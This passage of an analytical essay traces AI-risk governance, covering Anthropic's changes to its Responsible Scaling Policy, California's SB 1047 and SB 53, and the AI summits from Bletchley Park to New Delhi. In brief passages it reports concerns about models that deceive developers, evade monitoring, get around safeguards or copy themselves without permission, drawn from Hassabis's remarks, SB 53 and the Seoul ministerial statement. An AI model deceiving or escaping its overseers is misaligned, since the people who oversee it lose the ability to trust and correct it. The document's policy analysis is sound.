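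### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, four months after Amodei signed the extinction statement. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy tied the required safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. This required protection against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers.

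Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version before Anthropic changed the promise. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model from use or delete it, depending on which protection was missing. In the meantime, it would pause training any model at least as capable until it had implemented the security standard and shown that it was sufficient.

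A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the American government to act. The old promise to pause was therefore never absolute, but Anthropic treated pausing as the default.

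Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes the company's duty to delay depend on its competitors from the start. The duty also applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined roughly as those that could fit two years of AI progress into one.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic has not put them in place | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead; or all such competitors have shown that they can contain catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not matched them |
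| What it must do | Pause training of equally or more capable models; withdraw or delete the existing one if temporary measures fail | Delay development and deployment as needed |
| When it may go on | It has met the security standard and shown that this is enough | It can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or it has lost its lead; in the second case, it has matched its competitors |
| If a close rival is careless | It may lower its safeguards, but must admit the danger and lobby for regulation | It has no duty to delay |

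The most important case is the last row, where several companies are racing closely, one of them is careless, and neither condition for a delay applies. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In April 2026 it amended the policy to make clear that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, though that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

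Anthropic left some firm promises in place. It will maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do, and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review some of these reports. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others continued without strong protections, the most careless developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) repeats this reasoning almost word for word.

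Anthropic gave more practical reasons when it announced the February rewrite. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, as the biology results illustrate. Governments had moved slowly, and policymakers had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

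Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it, and Anthropic says it did so. The ambiguity of the tests therefore does not explain why it had to drop the promise. The ambiguity did more harm to its efforts to persuade other companies and governments, because an inconclusive test is a poor argument for regulating a whole industry.

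The difficulty of meeting stricter standards is a better explanation. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Crossing that threshold alone would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic had already introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But the next threshold required protection against theft by states. If Anthropic had kept the old promise, it might have had to stop training for a long time or use the exception in the footnote. It could also have made the higher standards easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

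Anthropic's own history gives some reason to think that competitors may copy its removal of a promise of restraint. By its account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow. But it also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

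Anthropic did not say it changed its policy because AI had become less dangerous. The new policy defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe potential harms, including existential threats. Amodei had written in January that a credible risk was enough for Anthropic to accept "quite significant costs" to address it. The February policy limits what Anthropic has promised to sacrifice, since the company no longer has to fall behind a careless rival.

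### Hassabis and Google

Hassabis signed the extinction statement in May 2023, as did his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the company's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. That October, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Countries had taken too long to coordinate on climate, he said, and "we can't afford the same delay with AI". The Future of Life Institute dates this remark to 2024, although the article it links to is from 2023. The later date would make the remark evidence that he was still giving such warnings a year later.

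He made similar statements in 2025. He told Time that AI, like nuclear energy, could be used for good but "could also be terribly destructive". In another interview he said that AGI was only a "handful of years away" and that he was very worried about AI systems that deceive people, which he called "incredibly dangerous". He wanted government security institutes to investigate the problem. Deception is relevant to fears of misalignment because developers cannot trust their safety tests if a model can hide its aims.

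Hassabis gave no probability in any of these remarks, so they can't show whether his estimate rose or fell. "Terribly destructive" is less specific than the sentence he signed in 2023, but Hassabis shows no sign of the change seen in Altman.

Google DeepMind also updated its safety framework in February and September 2025, paying more attention to extreme risks, including what the institute calls "rogue AI". Legg said that year that AI "can and should be regulated".

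At the Paris summit in February 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". His remarks there showed little concern about extreme risks, while Hassabis, who runs a laboratory inside Google, expressed a good deal in interviews. The institute found that extreme risks came up in Hassabis's interviews but rarely in the company's official communications, possibly because journalists chose many of the questions he answered.

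### Musk and xAI

Musk had been warning for longer than either of them. In 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter, and that September he told senators there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all".

Later, at a 2024 summit in Saudi Arabia, Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, and Axios reports that he has put the risk as high as 20%. These figures do not suggest that he had lost his fear. They also do not prove that he had grown more worried, since a risk above zero could already have meant 20%, and AI could go bad without killing everyone.

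Musk also founded xAI in 2023, the year he signed the letter. The two actions are not necessarily contradictory, because the signatories wanted every laboratory to pause together, and someone can favour a general pause while believing he should compete if there isn't one. Anthropic makes much the same argument about its own work.

Anthropic and xAI differ in how much they tell the public. Anthropic published the conditions under which it would delay a model and its reasons for weakening them. The Future of Life Institute found no information about extreme risks in xAI's corporate communications, even though two xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, had signed the extinction statement. Almost everything the institute could credit to xAI on the subject came from Musk.

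In 2014 Musk asked for oversight to prevent a loss of human control over AI. By November 2025 he was predicting that in the long term AI would "be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans". He said it was hard to imagine people remaining in charge if AI became vastly more intelligent than all of humanity.

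## California's bills on catastrophic AI harm

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. The companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement now had to take a position on binding legislation. Anthropic cautiously favoured the final version and OpenAI opposed it. Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill on the same danger, while Altman was softening his public warnings.

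One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June 2024, opens with a letter in which current and former AI company employees warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". It calls the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. The findings in Wiener's bill mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not extinction.

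### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered a modified version if the further training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could update the computing thresholds.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

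- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- a model acting with little human oversight does damage on the same scale, through conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a person had done it
- some other grave harm of comparable severity occurs

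The bill's wording on human oversight covered loss of control, since it did not require a human criminal. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with any trade secrets removed. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers.

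The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a later violation. Developers owed "reasonable care" but were not automatically liable for every disaster. A court could consider how thorough a company's safety protocol was and how it compared with its competitors' protocols.

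SB 1047 included the tests and audits that Altman had requested from the Senate in 2023, but not the licence. Companies would have written their own protocols and assessed their own models.

### The companies' letters

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its objections to the bill on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted the federal government to write the rules. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for a small number of experts. He warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, but did not claim that catastrophic harm was unlikely.

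Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to enforcement by the attorney general and a new state board, though not to the duties to test models and report incidents.

OpenAI's preference for federal law is consistent with Altman's 2023 requests to Congress, but in his May 2025 testimony he objected to more than state regulation.

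Amodei wrote to Newsom on the same day as Kwon's letter. In Anthropic (2024), he judged that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain. He expected that serious misuse of AI might become possible in one to three years, and thought the market was less likely to deal well with catastrophic risks than with other problems. He also pointed out that nothing at the time stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety tests, and that SB 1047 would change that.

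Anthropic had already won important concessions. Legislators had removed a proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have issued detailed guidance, and had narrowed the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. Amodei still worried about the rules for auditors and about court orders issued before any harm. His letter stopped short of endorsing the bill, but it was consistent with his signature on the extinction statement because he took the danger seriously and accepted a law to reduce it.

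Google is harder to judge because Hassabis had signed the extinction statement but the parent company dealt with the bill, so its lobbying is weak evidence of his own views. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes a letter in which Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that an Assembly committee listed Google as opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill, and Meta as having "concerns". Meta's leaders had not signed the statement, so their opposition was not a reversal.

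Some employees publicly disagreed with their companies. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on a statement supporting the bill, whose signatories believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons. The signatories included Hinton; Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal; and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence before he left.

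### The case against the bill, and the replies

Many opponents were concerned about open models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. In a letter published by Democrats on the House Science Committee (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that developers would stop releasing them if they could be liable for other people's misuse. She also thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that under SB 1047, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

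The shutdown duty applied only to models that the developer controlled, as Assembly staff had explained in June, so the fear of a remote off-switch was mistaken. The objection about liability was stronger, because the bill required developers to take reasonable care over many modified copies of their models, and nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. A cautious company might well have chosen not to release its model.

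Other opponents wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development. This was the central objection in the R Street Institute's joint letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). A law aimed at uses can punish a terrorist who asks an AI for help with a pathogen, though perhaps too late to prevent an attack. It works less well if a model does the damage on its own, because there may be no user to punish. Anthropic argued that developers' own safeguards could also prevent much of the misuse by others.

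OpenAI's argument for federal regulation was weak in practice because Congress had passed no such law. Wiener had no confidence that it would, and Amodei doubted it would act in time. Federal officials later tried to override state AI laws, which intensified the dispute over who should regulate AI.

Critics also thought the harms were speculative. Lofgren complained that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored problems people could already see, such as discrimination and misinformation. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (NetChoice, 2024) cited research that found models like ChatGPT could not acquire new skills on their own and therefore posed "no existential threat to humanity". That research concerned existing models, whereas Assembly staff described the bill as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

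Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, answered the charge that the risks were science fiction. They conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but said that some could emerge within years and considered them "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing. They called the bill "the bare minimum" and pointed out that it required no government permission to train or release a model. They also argued that companies should not mind being accountable for the dangers if these really were science fiction. But a company has to pay for tests and audits even if disaster never comes. Amodei's judgement that the burden was "feasible" for companies like his is a better answer to concerns about the bill's demands.

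Lofgren's best argument was that no standard tests could confirm with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm, so the state would be holding companies to standards that did not exist. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests in 2026 suggest that the problem was real. Amodei agreed in 2024 that the science of testing was young, but he concluded that companies should design their own safety plans and bear more liability if those plans were poor.

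### Newsom's veto

Newsom hinted at his doubts in May 2024, when he warned lawmakers against weakening California's lead in AI to "chase a shiny object". He vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's method. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting.

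Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in national security matters. He also thought the state might need its own law if Congress failed to act, a view closer to Amodei's than to OpenAI's.

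Newsom asked for more evidence than the bill's supporters thought necessary. He wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and several times contrasted real or demonstrable threats with the bill's approach. A demand for evidence can postpone a law indefinitely if the feared event has never happened. In a post quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. But Newsom then appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement, which suggests that he was not simply looking for an excuse to veto the bill. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

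### SB 53

The experts published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener turned their recommendations into a bill. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislative staff described the bill's last amended version as "much narrower than its predecessor".

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models and developers | Training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million | Training used more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
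| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a transparency report |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
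| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including any part outsiders played in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be, so a company can comply with a weak framework as long as it publishes the framework, follows it and does not mislead the public about the risks.

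Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out models by their size and cost, yet he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 does require annual advice on whether to update its definitions, which partly meets his demand for adaptability. The larger changes were that the legislature dropped SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases and its compulsory audits, and cut the possible penalties.

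SB 53, which became law three months after Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, addresses loss of control more explicitly than SB 1047. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this contributes to enough deaths, injuries or damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

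An accident that injures 51 people can meet the law's definition, and its duties are mostly about disclosure, so the law does not mean politicians had come to expect extinction. In terms of the four measures, the legal wording had become more explicit about losing control of AI, but the binding commitments were weaker than those the legislature had passed in 2024.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that legislative staff listed among SB 53's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed even this version. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers made further changes, though staff noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. New York also chose to require disclosure in its RAISE Act.

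## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

By the time California wrote loss of control into SB 53 in 2025, national governments had almost stopped mentioning it in their declarations at international AI summits. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Governments warned of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley, but the declaration they endorsed in New Delhi does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

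France had begun planning a different kind of summit long before JD Vance became US vice president, although his admirers credit his speech in Paris with changing the summits' focus.

### The official texts

The UK government published the first summit's text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains all three texts from Seoul. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published the fourth summit's text as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

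| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Host | United Kingdom | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | France, with India | India |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund |
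| Refusals and absences | None among the main AI powers | China is on neither list | The United States and the United Kingdom refused | None among the main AI powers |
| Strongest passage on risk | "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" | "Severe risks" could come from a model's ability or tendency "to evade human oversight" | "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" |

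The next table shows how often four terms appear in the body of each text, regardless of capitalization. The counts exclude titles, headings and lists of countries. They include "safety" in names such as "AI Safety Summit", but not the word "safe".

| Text | Safety | Severe | Catastrophic | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
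| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the leaders' declaration) | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris statement | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are crude. One of the 20 uses of "safety" in the Seoul ministers' statement is in the phrase "social safety nets", and one of the four in the Paris text is in the name of the Bletchley summit. None of the six texts contains the exact phrase "loss of control", although governments clearly discussed the idea at the first two summits.

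### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The summits presented AI as an opportunity from the start. The Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and calls for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. It also calls for action on bias, privacy and deceptive content. It does not mention extinction, although the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement about that risk less than six months earlier.

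The Bletchley Declaration devoted a long paragraph to frontier AI. It said substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", in part because nobody fully understood what the models could do. People who warn of extinction usually have these two dangers, misuse and misalignment, in mind. The governments that signed, including China and the United States, were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

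They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and the summit led to an international scientific report on the subject.

The word "catastrophic" disappeared in Seoul, but the ministers' statement describes the danger in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had within the previous seven months, so the missing word alone does not show that governments had begun to retreat. The ministers named two kinds of ability that could pose "severe risks": helping terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight. A model might escape oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 to require a test for self-copying.

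The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI. A threshold would mark the point at which a model's risks became severe unless its developer reduced them. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready to consider before the next summit, in France.

The agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul, where leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. The governments at Bletchley had looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but the Seoul hosts dropped "safety" from the summit's name. Adding innovation and inclusivity did not require the governments in Seoul to say less about danger.

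### What the companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies made their own promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI in its list of signatories. It also includes Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, now known as Z.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

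A UK government press release explained how the promises would work:

1. Each company would publish a safety framework that set out how it measured the risks of its frontier models.
2. The framework would identify the level at which a severe risk became "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. Companies would take advice on these thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate.
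3. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies were to publish their thresholds before the Paris summit.

The third promise went much further than the 2023 extinction statement, which committed its signatories to nothing. Companies such as Meta and IBM also made the promise, although their leaders did not share the fears expressed in the statement. A company can promise to stop at a danger point even if it doubts that it will ever reach one.

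The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, so a company could comply by setting them high or changing them later. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic made its duty to delay depend on its competitors. Its Seoul promise had no exception for cases where rivals are careless, but the new policy allows it to continue in that situation. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text let it define what was intolerable, but in that case the third promise was weaker than its wording suggested.

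### How France changed the agenda

The third summit had its new name by May 2024, more than five months before Donald Trump's election victory. The leaders in Seoul wrote in the last paragraph of their declaration that month that they looked forward to meeting at "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France".

French and Indian officials also began work on AI governance for the summit before the election. Singh and Verdier report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that their working group met for seven months to prepare for the summit, so it first met in the summer of 2024. It included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group took a deliberately broad view of governance, with safety frameworks as one item alongside technical standards and ethics guidelines.

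France invited far more people than Britain had. Participants came from over 100 countries, and the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) puts their number at more than 1,000, including heads of state, business executives and campaigners. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was co-chair. The final statement sets out six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries
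- keeping AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration
- improving the future of work
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- coordinating international governance

The signatories also said they had discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of the summits, and they recognised the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

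France had economic reasons for the change. The Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to promote an optimistic vision of AI, and that the organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI industry and make it a credible competitor to America's and China's. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, which suits data centres. Macron joked that while Americans might "drill, baby, drill", the French would "plug, baby, plug". A background note from his office, the Élysée (2025), called for a coalition of European companies to help produce "tomorrow's international artificial intelligence champions".

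The organisers did not deny that AI could do harm, but they worried that France might have to depend on technology that other countries controlled. Their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI that would serve everyone, fit "our world view" and "preserve our sovereignty". The worry about dependence is reasonable, but it has little to do with whether humans would keep control of AI.

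The statement was finished before Vance spoke on 11 February. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which its secretariat circulated on 7 February, contains the text "to be adopted" in Paris. Trump had been president since 20 January, so his officials could have influenced the last drafts, but not the name, the choice of co-chair or the first months of the working group.

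### Vance's speech

In his first address abroad as vice president, Vance told the audience within a minute that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had given the first summit its name, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said that conferences on new technology were often too self-conscious and too averse to risk, and that AI called for "precisely the opposite".

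He then made four points.

Vance's first point was about American leadership. He said the Trump administration would keep American AI "the gold standard" worldwide and ensure that the most powerful systems were built in the United States, with chips designed and made there. He invited other countries to be partners, and said trust between them would need international rules that encouraged AI rather than strangling it.

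His second point was that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He complained about two European laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. He said small firms faced endless legal costs under the GDPR and some blocked European users. He added that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also welcomed the "deregulatory flavor" of conversations at the conference, so he found the summit more sympathetic than some later accounts of a clash suggest.

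Vance's third point was about political bias and censorship. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

His fourth point was that AI would make workers more productive and would "never replace human beings". He thought too many industry leaders missed this when they talked about their fear of replacing workers. He said his administration would give American workers "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions.

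In its summary *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), the law firm Mintz expected these four priorities to shape the AI Action Plan that the administration was then drafting.

Vance's best-known line on risk was that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and said he wanted to stop adversaries from acquiring abilities "that threaten all of our people". These are all forms of misuse by hostile states. He did not raise the possibility that an American system might escape the control of the company that built it.

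Vance ended with a story about the sword of Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. A sword is dangerous in the wrong hands, but the revolutionaries had needed such weapons to win their freedom. He added that not every safety concern should be dismissed, but that governments had to focus on the opportunity.

### Who gains from safety rules?

Vance told the leaders in the room that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were often companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

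The argument has some force, because a large company can afford audits, lawyers and licence applications that could ruin a start-up. In 2023 the head of OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and a government that took up his proposal would have had good reason to check whether it would protect OpenAI from competition.

But by February 2025 the description was out of date. Six months earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and Google had wanted it amended, while some of the bill's most prominent supporters were academics. Its cost threshold would also have exempted most start-ups.

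A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, as makers of expensive safety equipment do. Vance's question is a good reason to examine how a regulation is designed, but it is not evidence about how likely an AI system is to help someone make a pathogen or to escape its developer's control.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation and claimed that it had "reset the global dialogue" on AI policy. The first description is fair, but the second gives Vance too much credit, since the organisers had already moved the summit away from frontier risk. His contribution was to attack regulation openly on behalf of the country with the most advanced AI companies, whereas the French had mostly turned to other topics.

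### Two refusals

China, India and all 27 EU members signed the Paris statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, as Business Standard (2025) and other outlets reported. The two governments had different objections.

The British government explained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Britain had hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second, and the Paris text included little of what it had worked for at those meetings. The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but they did not mention the shared thresholds ministers had hoped would be proposed by then. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

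Vance's speech is the best guide to why the United States didn't sign. Three reasons can be inferred, and any of them might have been enough. He wanted less international supervision of AI, while the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both of which came out of a United Nations agreement. The signatories also called for attention to gender equality and linguistic diversity, which was awkward for an administration campaigning against what it saw as ideological bias in AI. And Vance had warned countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments when China was about to sign.

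Britain wanted the Paris statement to say more about security, while the United States probably thought it already said too much about governance. PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* described a "three-way rift" between an American hands-off approach, stricter European rules and China's rapid expansion through state-backed companies. Britain's position does not fit easily into any of the three.

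### Was the wider agenda a retreat?

Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Like Vance, he wanted democracies to lead in AI, and like the French organisers, he wanted everyone to prepare for its effects on the economy. He also wanted governments to pay more attention to its security risks. Bengio, who chaired the scientific report that followed from Bletchley Park, also considered the summit a missed opportunity. He thought the science showed major risks, close enough that world leaders needed to take them much more seriously.

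Defenders of the Paris agenda can reply that Bletchley Park was too narrow. Only 28 countries signed its declaration, and most governments had no say in it. For a country with no frontier AI company, the most pressing questions may be whether its people will have access to the technology, what it will do to their jobs, and whether a handful of foreign firms will control it. The Bletchley signatories had also called issues such as bias and privacy "critically important". The Paris summit gave such problems more time and brought in dozens of governments that had not been at the first meeting.

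This is a good defence of what France added, but it doesn't justify leaving out severe risks. The signatories could have kept a sentence about them next to the ones about energy and jobs. The ministers in Seoul had included long passages on innovation and inclusivity as well as two paragraphs on weapons and escape from human oversight. The signatories didn't have to drop the subject because more governments took part, either. In Seoul, the small group of leaders used milder language than the much larger group of ministers did a day later.

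The Paris statement was a retreat on three of the four measures: wording, prominence and, because it omitted the thresholds, policy. It cannot show the fourth, what the governments believed. Britain refused to sign partly because it thought the text understated some of the risks, and some of the governments that signed may have thought so too.

### The G7 and the New Delhi summit

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, also shifted its focus from safety toward adoption. In 2023 its members started the Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The leaders in Seoul endorsed that work as a way to make AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy". In June 2025, the G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, and issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity*. The statement deals mainly with the adoption of AI in government and small businesses and with AI's energy needs,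 and it does not contain the word "safety". Two G7 members, Britain and the United States, had rejected the Paris text four months earlier.

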